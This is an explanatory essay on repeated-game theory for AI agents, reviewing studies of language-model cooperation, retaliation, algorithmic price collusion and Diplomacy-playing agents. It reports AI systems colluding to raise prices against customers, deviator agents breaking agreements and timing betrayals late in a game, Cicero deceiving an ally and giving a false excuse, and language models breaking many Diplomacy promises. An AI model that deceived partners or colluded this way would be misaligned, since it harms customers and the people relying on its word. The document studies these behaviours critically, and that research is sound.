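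Other models also differ in whether they respond to δ, the chance that the game continues. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. From the answers they reconstructed a strategy and calculated how it would fare against any opponent. When they raised the chance of the game ending from 1% to 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative, as theory predicts, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.3-70B did not change. GPT-4 had earlier not responded to δ either, according to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), although δ is the strongest known influence on how much people cooperate in repeated games.

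An owner's instructions can lead an agent to defect however long the game is likely to last. When Pal and colleagues told the models to try to get more points than the other agent, which amounts to β = 1, four of the five defected in every round, as the threshold implies they should. But Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o also defected almost always when told only to maximise their own points. An agent with that goal has β = 0 and should cooperate with a partner that retaliates, if the game is likely to continue. A roaster that gives its agent a purely selfish goal may therefore get an agent too aggressive to serve it well.

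More recent models vary in how strongly they react to such cues. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that models produced with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated less than 3% of the time against every type of opponent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated 41% of the time with one another and 63% of the time with the other types.

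### Bad agreements can last too

Threats can support many arrangements besides mutual cooperation. An agent in the roasters' game can secure at least 1 a round by defecting, whatever its partner does. By the folk theorem, any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1 and each player gets more than it could secure alone. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anybody had published it.

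Suppose A demands to buy privately every third month, expects B to always keep to the joint order, and threatens to defect permanently if B objects. A then averages 2.33 a round and B only 1.33. B still does better by submitting than by provoking permanent defection, so the arrangement is an equilibrium if δ is high enough. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium.

The folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, not that it will happen. The agents still have to settle on one of many equilibria. Cheap talk can help them agree, because both lose if they don't, but each will argue for the equilibrium that favours it.

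### Threats worth carrying out

A threat deters only if the agent that made it would still want to carry it out. Game theorists test this with subgame perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which every threat and promise is still worth keeping when the time comes to act on it. Grim trigger's threat passes this test because mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the single round, so neither agent gains by ending the punishment alone.

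However, both agents would gain by ending the punishment together. At δ = 0.8, the rest of the game is worth 10 to each agent if they return to cooperation and 5 if the punishment continues. A cheat could point this out and propose returning to cooperation. If it expects its partner to accept, cheating yields 3 now and mutual cooperation afterwards, for a total of 11. That is more than the 10 it would get by never cheating, so the threat of punishment no longer deters it.

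Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin addressed this problem in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989) by asking which agreements are renegotiation-proof, meaning that the parties never all prefer to switch from the agreed response to another part of the same agreement. Permanent mutual defection fails this test. One response that passes requires the cheat to cooperate for one round while its victim defects, after which both cooperate again. The victim gets 3 in that round and would get only 2 by forgiving at once, so it has no reason to waive the penalty.

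The cheat has a reason to accept. If it defects instead of making amends, it gets 1 rather than 0 in that round but faces the same penalty in the next, an expected loss of 1.6 at δ = 0.8. The lowest δ at which this agreement holds is again (1 + 2β)/(2 + β), so rivals can use it whenever they could use grim trigger.

| Response to one act of cheating, at δ = 0.8 and β = 0 | Cheat's total | Victim's total |
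|---|---|---|
| Permanent mutual defection | 7 | 4 |
| One round of amends | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| No cheating, for comparison | 10 | 10 |

The milder response protects the victim much better but is a weaker deterrent. It leaves the cheat only 0.6 worse off, so a small unforeseen temptation could make cheating worthwhile.

Groups face a further difficulty because punishing a cheat can be expensive for the punisher. Suppose a third roaster joins the arrangement and the members agree to exclude any cheat from the next container. Refusing to share the container with a cheat costs each of the other two 0.5 in extra freight. If both must refuse to preserve future cooperation, worth 1 a round to each, then each will refuse, because the expected gain of 4 later exceeds the 0.5 lost now. But if one refusal is enough to deter cheating, each would rather leave it to the other.

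The agreement can deal with this by treating a failure to punish as cheating, or by paying those who punish. Either way, the members have to be able to see who punished.

### Mistaken accusations and forgiveness

So far each agent has known exactly what its partner did. In practice, the importer might run out of beans for reasons unrelated to either roaster, and an agent might wrongly conclude that its partner had bought them. If each of two grim-trigger agents wrongly sees a defection in 1% of rounds, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and then ends for good.

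Tit-for-tat recovers more easily, but still poorly. After one mistaken retaliation, the two agents take turns punishing each other and average a payoff of 1.5 a round instead of 2, until another mistake happens to break the pattern.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make honest behaviour less rewarding. Suppose a partner retaliates for one round after a fraction d of real defections and after a fraction f of cooperative moves, which it misreads as defections. An agent with no rivalry does at least as well by cooperating when 2δ(d − f) is at least 1. At δ = 0.8, d must exceed f by at least 62.5 percentage points. A monitor that catches 70% of private purchases but wrongly flags 10% of honest months falls just short, with a difference of 60 points.

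Forgiving a defection weakens deterrence in the same way as failing to notice it. An agent that plays generous tit-for-tat copies its partner but forgives some defections at random, which keeps a single mistake from causing a long run of retaliation. At δ = 0.8, an agent that observes its partner perfectly can forgive up to 37.5% of defections before its partner gains by defecting. Rivalry lowers this limit. At δ = 0.9, an agent can forgive up to 44% of defections by a partner with β = 0, but only 11% if the partner has β = 0.5.

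*Playing repeated games with large language models* (first posted in 2023), by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, tested models in short repeated games against one another, simple programmed strategies and people. GPT-4 defected permanently after the other player defected once, even if that player cooperated from then on. This strategy, known as grim trigger, is vulnerable to mistakes. Other models of that period were more lenient. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and rarely retaliated against opponents that defected only occasionally.

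Later models vary as widely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Cooperates in the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
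| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

Affonso describes the Claude models as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini models as grudge-holders. The difference between forgiveness rates of 4.5% and 2.8% is too small to support that distinction, since the Claude and Gemini models in the table played each game only once against each opponent. Those opponents were programmed strategies, some of which always defected, and it is sensible not to forgive an opponent that always defects. GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models, so its figures are not strictly comparable. It is clearer that most of these models reciprocate cooperation and GPT-5 Nano does not.

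Results for the same model can also differ widely between experiments. Affonso found that Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2% of the time after its partner defected. Yet Pal and colleagues found that it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. They tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma, with settings that made the models' answers nearly deterministic, while Affonso pooled results from ten kinds of cooperation game, with more random answers. A figure for one model's forgiveness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which game it came from.

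Pal and colleagues also show how a partner can exploit forgiveness. Claude Sonnet 4 played a strategy called Forgiver, which defects after a partner has exploited it but cooperates again after a round of mutual defection. With their payoffs, a partner that always defects against this strategy gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, always defecting earns slightly more if the game might end after any round. If that chance is 1% a round, the defector expects 301 points, compared with 300 from mutual cooperation.

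Defecting gains a selfish partner only one point, so it would have hardly any reason to do so, but the victim's total falls from 300 to about 50. A partner that is even slightly rivalrous would therefore defect every time. Claude's strategy won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues ran among the five models' strategies, but its opponents there were mostly cooperative. It would be a poor choice for a roaster whose competitor profits from the roaster's losses.

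Some evidence suggests that models can adjust to their partner. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classic strategies. The models scored about as well as the best of these strategies, and when an opponent changed its strategy mid-game, they responded within a few rounds.

### Long memories and lasting feuds

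Retaliation requires some memory of what the partner did, but more memory is not always better. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven openly available models play four social dilemmas against copies of themselves. Each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, up to a limit of 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

When seven models could see no previous rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 3% to 82%. When they could see one, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time. The change fits the theory of retaliation well, because agents can only retaliate against cheating they remember, and the prompt had told the models to aim for long-term reward and that another round was very likely.

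Longer histories then reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives four examples.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 92% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1% | 51% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that retaliation sustains itself through the record of past rounds. One defection provokes another, both stay in the record the agents see for dozens of rounds, and the agents come to treat defection as the established pattern. This is far more retaliation than deterrence needs, since at δ = 0.99 the roasters' agents could forgive almost half of all defections without making cheating profitable.

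To test whether the content of the history mattered and not just its length, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way. Removing the instruction to reason step by step also increased cooperation in many cases. In the game where reasoning reduced Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation the most, the model cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. The models often listed past defections at length in their written reasoning, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

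Liu and colleagues also gave Mistral-7B extra training on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. Its cooperation also rose in the other three games, which it had not trained on. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned simply to cooperate.

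None of these remedies is safe to use among rivals without further tests. An agent that sees a falsified history will trust a partner that has been cheating it. Liu and colleagues found that forgetting helped most when both agents did it. When they paired a Llama-4-Scout agent that could see two past rounds of the trust game with a partner that could see 80, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated 28 percentage points more often.

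### A known last round

Retaliation stops deterring cheating when both agents know which round will be the last. Suppose the roasters plan exactly ten joint orders. Nobody can punish cheating in the tenth, so both agents defect there. Their behavior in the ninth order then can't affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order. Game theorists call this backward induction. It depends on each agent expecting the other to reason the same way.

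Language models rarely follow backward induction to its conclusion, which is to defect in every round. Pal and colleagues told five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds. Four cooperated in every round, including the last, where defecting gives a higher score whatever the partner does. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth.

In Affonso's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. This was good play against the opponents it faced, because a programmed tit-for-tat player does not anticipate the end of the game. The best reply to such a player is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. The Claude models cooperated in 57% to 59% of final rounds, which is harder to interpret. They seldom cooperated with opponents that had just defected, so they may have been reciprocating in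 the last round as they had in earlier ones. Affonso also considers it possible that these models value cooperation for its own sake, or that they don't apply backward induction.

Owners can avoid the problem by not fixing an end date, since with a constant chance of another order, an agent that cheats could still face retaliation. If they must fix one, they need something other than retaliation to deter cheating on the last order. For two agents with no rivalry, a deposit of more than 1 would be enough if an agent lost it by cheating.

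### Reputation among changing partners

Many agents will deal with a given partner only once, so a victim of cheating cannot retaliate. Other agents can retaliate instead if they learn what happened. Suppose the importer's platform pairs each roaster's agent with a new partner every month and shows that partner the agent's record. Here δ is the chance that the agent places another joint order with any partner.

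The simplest rule, which theorists call image scoring, is to cooperate with agents that cooperated last time and defect against the rest. The rule breaks down when an honest agent meets a cheat. Defecting against the cheat spares the honest agent a loss of 1, but it also goes on the honest agent's record, and its next partner will punish it. At δ = 0.8, the expected loss from that punishment is 1.6. The honest agent does better by cooperating with the cheat, so cheats go unpunished and the rule stops deterring them.

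Under a better rule, which theorists call standing, an agent's reputation also depends on whom it acted towards. Defecting against a partner in good standing damages the agent's reputation, but defecting against a known cheat does not, so agents can punish cheats without harming their own reputations. An agent with no rivalry cooperates with partners in good standing if 2δq is at least 1, where q is the chance that its next partner sees its record. At δ = 0.8, partners must see the record at least 62.5% of the time.

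Judging by standing requires more information, since an observer must know the partner's standing at the time as well as what the agent did. It also gives rivals a reason to lie, because a false report that makes the next partner defect lowers its target's payoff by 2, which is worth 2β to a competitor with rivalry weight β. Reports are therefore safer from a party that handles the orders and has no stake in the rivalry than from the roasters.

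Software agents can also escape a bad record by registering under a new name. If newcomers start in good standing, an agent can cheat, gain 1 and return next month with a clean record. A high enough registration fee removes this incentive. At δ = 0.8, the fee must be at least 1.25, because the agent pays to re-register only if there is another order. Honest newcomers also pay the fee, but only once.

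There is little evidence so far that language models cooperate out of concern for their reputation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told five small open models that their opponent would change between rounds, and matched them with opponents that had no memory, so cooperating could not lead to better treatment later. Several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people in comparable experiments. These models would probably have cooperated whether or not they had a reputation to protect. Where models' cooperation depends on retaliation, changing partners can reduce it. Liu and colleagues cite CoopEval, a 2026 set of tests in which cooperation deteriorated further when co-players varied between rounds.

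### The same threats can sustain a cartel

The roasters save on shipping when they fill a container together. Their agents could use the same threats to stop each other from undercutting prices to cafés. That agreement would also raise both roasters' profits, but most of the gain would come from cafés paying more. The payoff tables for the two agreements could look identical, because they include only the roasters' payoffs.

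Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that pricing programs can learn to collude without being instructed to. Their programs set prices by trial and error in a simulated market and did not communicate. They learned to charge more than competing sellers would, and they answered a price cut with a temporary price war before gradually returning to high prices. This forgiving punishment deters undercutting without ending the collusion.

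Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on language models also set prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how far above that level the prices rose.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested agents running on Google's Gemini Pro in two market games. In one, a Cournot game, two agents each chose a quantity, and the total determined the price. Each agent earned its own quantity times (15 minus the total quantity). The agents began at the Nash equilibrium of 5 units each. One agent cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed in the third, and by the fifth both had settled on 3.75, the quantity that maximises their joint profit.

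The researchers then made one agent break the arrangement by choosing 5.625 units, the most profitable response to a partner at 3.75. The other retaliated by raising its quantity to 5. When the researchers cut the offender's quantity to 2.5 in the next round, its partner resumed cooperating at 3.75. Cooperation broke down near the known end of the game. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in the ninth round, and in the tenth an agent played its most profitable response, 5.25.

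Yao and colleagues call the outcome cooperative and socially optimal, but their measure of social welfare adds up only the agents' own payoffs. The formula for those payoffs also describes the profits of two sellers with no production costs, whose customers will pay a price of 15 minus the total quantity on sale. If the customers' gains are counted too, the outcome is not socially optimal.

| | Sellers compete | Sellers collude |
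|---|---|---|
| Quantity per seller | 5 | 3.75 |
| Price | 5 | 7.50 |
| Profit per seller | 25 | 28.1 |
| Customers' gain (value of goods minus price paid) | 50 | 28.1 |

The sellers together gain about 6 and their customers lose about 22. Some of that loss is money that moves to the sellers, and the rest comes from purchases that customers no longer make at the higher price.

The other game was an auction in which agents divided a resource in proportion to their bids. At the Nash equilibrium, each of two agents bids 0.5 and earns a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each gets the same share and earns 0.9, while the seller's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. The prompt explained that lower bids would benefit all the bidders and advised the agents to match a low bid and punish a high one. The result therefore shows that the model can operate a bidding ring when its owner describes one, but is little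 evidence of whether it would invent one.

The conditions for a stable cartel match those for a stable joint order. With permanent punishment, two sellers in the Cournot game can sustain the high price if δ is at least 0.53, or at least 0.61 if each has a rivalry weight of 0.5. Agents that dislike each other's success therefore find it harder to keep sharing a container, and also harder to collude against their customers.

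Yao and colleagues found that groups of more than two agents could cooperate when each saw the others' individual choices, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. A market operator could therefore make it harder for a cartel to collude by publishing only totals, but this would also make it harder for honest partners to tell which of them had broken a legitimate agreement.

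## Agreed plans among rivals: the Diplomacy experiments

In most of the games so far, each agent chooses between a few moves, and the payoffs stay the same from round to round. Real rivals usually first have to work out what to agree on, and what they do now may change how strong each of them is later. Researchers have studied agreements under these harder conditions in Diplomacy, a board game in which players depend on one another's help but only one can win.

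### How Diplomacy works

Seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power in the years before the First World War. Some provinces on the map contain supply centres. A player who gains centres can build more units, and a player who holds 18, a majority, wins. Each turn, all the players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

Diplomacy involves no luck. Every unit has a strength of 1, so two units that try to enter the same province block each other. A nearby unit can use its turn to support one of them, which raises its strength to 2. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives the example of a unit in Burgundy and a unit in Gascony that both try to enter Paris. If a unit in Picardy supports the one from Burgundy, that unit gets in. Otherwise, neither does. Players can support one another's units as well as their own, so two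 allies can take provinces that neither could take alone.

The players negotiate in private before writing their orders, but nothing they say is binding. A player can promise support and then attack the ally that was relying on it. Allies also know that neither can win outright without eventually turning on the other.

Diplomacy has only one winner, so a player can raise its chance of winning only by lowering someone else's. Two players can both gain from an alliance, but only at the expense of the other five. This makes an alliance more like a price cartel than like the roasters' shared container.

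### How the agents choose a plan

The most detailed experiments on agreements in Diplomacy come from the AI company DeepMind. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that could play the game but not talk. The agents had learned to imitate human players, then improved through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success). They could suggest plausible orders for any player and estimate every player's chance of winning from any position. The researchers then stopped training the agents and gave them a way to make agreements.

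In these experiments, an agreement specifies the set of actions each partner may take on the next turn. Red might agree to move its unit from Piedmont to Marseilles and not to move its unit from the Ruhr to Burgundy, while Green agrees to move its unit from Brest to Gascony. A partner that takes an action outside its set breaks the agreement.

In one version of the experiment, two agents could agree only to keep peace for one turn. Neither would then move against the other's units or supply centres, or help another unit do so. To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulated the next turn many times with both sides free to do anything, and again with both keeping the peace. It proposed peace if peace gave it a better average chance of winning, and the agreement took effect if both sides proposed it.

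In the other version, partners agreed on exact orders for all their units. Each agent could offer one joint plan to every other player. It then chose a single plan from those it had offered or received, and two agents had a deal only if they chose the same one. They could also mark both of the plans they had offered each other as acceptable. An agent that made greedy offers was likely to get no deal, because its intended partner could choose somebody else's plan.

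No agent could check every plan, since Diplomacy allows between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders per turn. Instead, each agent sampled promising orders for itself and its partner, paired them, and simulated the next turn under each pair. It scored the results with the Nash bargaining product, which multiplies the two partners' gains over what they would get without a deal. A plan that leaves either partner worse off scores zero.

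Suppose A would get 2 and B would get 1 without a deal, and they can choose among three plans.

| Payoffs under the plan (A, B) | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5, 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3, 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The product is highest for the plan that gives A 5 and B 4. A would rather have 6 and B would rather have 5, but either of those plans gives the other player little reason to agree. The result doesn't depend on the units each player uses to measure its payoff, because doubling all of B's payoffs would double all three products.

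The result does depend on what each player could get elsewhere. If A could get 4.8 from a deal with a third player, its gain from the (5, 4) plan would shrink to 0.2 and the product to 0.6. The (6, 2) plan would then be chosen, because its product would be 1.2. An agent with a good alternative can therefore insist on a larger share. Kramár and colleagues allowed for this by having each agent simulate the deals that all the other pairs might make, then adjust its estimate of what each player would get without the deal in question.

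The researchers tested these negotiators against the original silent agents in seven-player games, with one to six negotiators per game. No agent could break an agreement in this first experiment. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents when they could agree on exact joint plans, and up to 56% more often when they could make peace agreements. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators, because each had more possible partners.

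The ratio of 2.49 makes the benefit to the negotiators look larger than it was. If every game has a winner, seven equal players each win 14.3% of the time. In a game with six negotiators and one silent agent, a ratio of 2.49 means that each negotiator wins about 15.6% of the time and the silent agent about 6.3%. Most of the difference comes from the silent agent's losses. If all seven could negotiate, each would again win 14.3% of the time.

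### Agents that break their agreements

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their agreements. One kind, the simple deviator, negotiated like the others but chose its orders as though it had agreed to nothing. Another, the conditional deviator, assumed that its partner would keep the agreement, then compared the best orders it could find with the best orders the agreement allowed. It broke the agreement if it expected to gain anything by doing so.

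Even the simple deviator won significantly more often than agents that always kept their word, and the conditional deviator won two to three times as often as they did. Sharing an exact joint plan with a deviator is especially dangerous, because the deviator then knows where all of the agent's units will go. The roasters' agents run the same risk when they tell each other which beans they need.

The researchers tried two defences. One kind of agent refused to make further agreements with a player that had broken one with it. The other, a sanctioning agent, went further and tried to make that player lose. Until it was betrayed, it chose the orders that gave it the best chance of winning. After that, it chose orders to maximise its own chance minus α times the betrayer's, with α set to 1.

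The number α works like the rivalry weight β, except that it applies only to a player that has broken an agreement. Suppose a sanctioning agent can choose between two sets of orders after a betrayal.

| Orders | Own chance of winning | Deviator's chance | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue its own victory | 20% | 30% | 20 | −10 |
| Attack the deviator | 18% | 15% | 18 | 3 |

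When another agent breaks an agreed plan, an agent that cares only about winning pursues its own victory. A sanctioning agent instead attacks the deviator, accepting a drop of 2 percentage points in its own chance of winning to reduce the deviator's chance by 15.

Refusing to deal with deviators greatly reduced their advantage, although deviators could still win more often when few of the other players used this defence. Sanctioning was much more effective. When sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won far more often than conditional deviators. Both kinds of defending agent kept the benefits of negotiation because they treated honest partners exactly as ordinary negotiators did.

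However, these deviators were easy to deter. They broke agreements whenever they saw even a slight gain, so they usually made enemies early in the game. A more patient deviator would wait for a better time to break an agreement.

### Betrayal late in the game

Kramár and colleagues built a deviator that learned when to break agreements, to test how well sanctioning worked against it. It kept every agreement until a turn when its immediate gain from deviating was above one threshold and its opponents' ability to retaliate was below another. After that it behaved like a conditional deviator for the rest of the game.

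The agent measured the threat of retaliation as the smaller of two numbers, the chance of winning of the strongest player it had an agreement with and the combined chance of all the other opponents. Suppose that after breaking an agreement, the deviator would have a 55% chance of winning, its strongest partner 8% and everyone else a combined 37%. The threat is 8%, because the partner is too weak to retaliate strongly. If the partner had 40% and everyone else 5%, the threat would be only 5%. A partner that strong is the deviator's main competitor and probably wants to bring it down anyway, so the deviator has little goodwill to lose.

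The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games with each pair. In every game, one deviator faced six sanctioning agents. The table shows how the deviator behaved with the thresholds that won it the most games.

| | Peace agreements | Exact joint plans |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
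| Average turn on which it broke an agreement | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games in which it did so | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Against opponents that retaliated, the deviator did best by keeping its agreements almost all the time. In most games it never broke one, and when it did, it waited until about four-fifths of the way through the game. Kramár and colleagues note that human Diplomacy players also tend to keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

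The deviator's advantage was tiny. If every game has a winner, winning 1.7% more often than the others means winning 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%, or about two extra wins in a thousand. The true advantage may be even smaller, because the ratio has a standard error of about 1.4% with 40,000 games, and the researchers report the best of the many settings they tried. The deviator won 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement, but that figure doesn't measure how much the betrayal helped, because the deviator waited for positions that favoured it and would have won many of those games anyway.

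But this deviator could adjust only two thresholds, and it made the same offers as an honest negotiator. It couldn't invent a false excuse, persuade its victim to forgive it, or plan several turns ahead to steer a partner into a weak position. An agent that could do these things might gain more from betrayal.

The defence also had information that many real agents would lack, because all orders become public at the end of a turn and a victim always knows whether its partner kept the agreement. The roasters' agents would often have to guess, and a permanent sanction does lasting damage when the accusation is mistaken.

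### Why sanctioning may not last

Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is not quite at an equilibrium, because one of them could do slightly better by betraying a partner late in the game, as the patient deviator does.

The sanctioning agent could also do better by not punishing. In the example above, it loses 2 percentage points and the deviator loses 15. Since the seven players' chances add up to 100%, the other five gain 17 points between them. As with the three roasters, each agent would rather leave the punishing to another.

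If agents kept learning as they played, some might therefore stop punishing. Betrayal would then become more profitable, more agents would betray their partners, and the remaining punishers would have more deviators to fight. Bachrach and Kramár warn that cooperation could gradually erode in this way. The experiment kept the agents' basic skills fixed after initial training, so it does not show how quickly this would happen or where it would end.

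A betrayal in Diplomacy can leave the victim too weak to retaliate, whereas a victim in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can always retaliate as strongly as before because the payoffs are the same in every round. The deviator in Diplomacy may also win before anyone else can respond. Playing many games against the same opponents would give agents more reason to keep their word near the end of each game. Kramár and colleagues also suggest reputation systems and some equivalent of a court.

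Changing what counts as winning might help too. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) describes a variant called Welfare Diplomacy, which runs for a fixed number of years and has no single winner. Each year, players score one point for every supply centre they control beyond the number of units they have. A player with six centres and six units scores zero that year, but if it disbands four units it scores four. Two neighbours can both gain by disarming, and neither has to overtake the other to do well. They still need to trust each other, since a player that disarms is easier to attack, and a fixed final year removes the threat of retaliation at the end.

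### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, negotiated with human players in ordinary English, whereas DeepMind's agents could exchange only formal agreements. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe entering Cicero in 40 games of an online league without telling its opponents that it was a machine. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

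Cicero combined a planning program with a language model trained on nearly 13 million messages from human games. It wrote each message in four steps:

1. It predicted what every player would do, using the position on the board and the conversation so far.
2. It planned its own orders and the orders it wanted its partner to give.
3. The language model wrote possible messages that fitted this plan.
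4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

Cicero repeated these steps whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its latest plan. To make its messages match its plans, the researchers trained its language model on messages from human games, each labelled with the orders it seemed to reflect. The labels came from a model trained only on exchanges in which the players did not appear to be lying. Experts judged Cicero's messages in 126 situations, before any filtering, and found that 93% were consistent with its plan. The language model achieved 83% without a plan to guide it.

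This design linked each message to what Cicero intended at the time, but if Cicero found a better plan after making a promise, it would play the better plan. The messages were also based on Cicero's own planning only for the current turn. For later turns, the orders that guided them came from a model that imitated human players.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, accused Cicero of lying, betraying its allies and planning its deceptions in advance. They were responding to Meta's claims that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful" and would never intentionally attack its allies. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there, and once England was reassured, it told Germany they were ready to attack. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained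 that it had expected Russia to betray it. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, it told a human player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The North Sea case is the hardest to defend, because Cicero had arranged the attack before making the promise. The gap in the design may explain this, since a promise to help later would have depended on predictions of what a human player might do, and Cicero could have made it without consulting its own plans. The deception would then be less calculated than it looks, but it still misled England. Park and colleagues chose their examples from game transcripts, so the examples show that Cicero deceived people but not how often.

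Markus Zijlstra, an expert player on the Cicero team, gives a different account in *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). He says that Cicero generally fell silent before betraying someone, rather than lying about its plans. Its messages had to match its plans, so any message to the victim would have revealed the attack, and the filters rejected all of them as harmful to its position. On the next turn, Cicero often apologised for not seeing the other player's message in time, probably because people in its training data often said this after a silence. Players tended to believe the excuse unless Cicero used it on them repeatedly.

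Zijlstra's account defends Cicero's honesty only in a narrow sense. A filter meant to stop Cicero from sending damaging messages also kept its partners from learning anything until it was too late, and Cicero's apology afterwards was false. Zijlstra says he was also misled by Diplodocus, another Meta system, which played a version of the game without messages. It signalled friendship by repeatedly supporting his units when they needed no support, then attacked when he lowered his guard.

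Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often Cicero broke its word. They ran 24 games between people and several copies of Cicero, and told the human players that some of their opponents were machines. A program compared what players said they would do with the orders they gave, and the human players marked any message they believed was a lie. Cicero won 20 of the games.

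| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Messages the recipient took for lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a human | 6,960 | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| Human to a human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | not recorded |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, although the program found that Cicero broke its commitments half as often as people did. Their suspicions are poor evidence of lying. They marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but only five of these were among the 45 that the senders had admitted were false. The players lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of those to other people.

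The program's results aren't very reliable either. Only about half of the broken commitments it reported were real, and it missed nearly a third of the real ones. It compared individual moves with recent messages, so it could not detect a false promise of alliance like the one England received. The comparison between Cicero and people holds only if the program made similar mistakes about both. Even so, Cicero does not appear to have succeeded by breaking promises more often than its opponents did.

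Cicero's messages also did little to help it. Wongkamjan and colleagues had seven copies of Cicero play one another, with three able to send messages and four silent. An agent gained only 0.2 supply centres on average when it sent messages about actual moves instead of random ones, and the difference could easily have been chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained an agent 2.8. DeepMind's negotiators benefited much more from communication when they could rely on their agreements, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that this reliability was the reason.

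### How language models keep their promises

Cicero needed to learn from years' worth of human games, but more recent researchers have had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in words, passes messages between players and collects their orders. The model they were testing always played France. Its six opponents were usually copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model from Mistral.

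The researchers tracked the promises that four models made over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified each promise and sorted it by type, and another copy used that turn's orders to judge whether the model had kept it. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. The table shows how often the models broke each type of promise.

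| Model | Defence (such as non-aggression) | Staying neutral | Joint attack | Supporting a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
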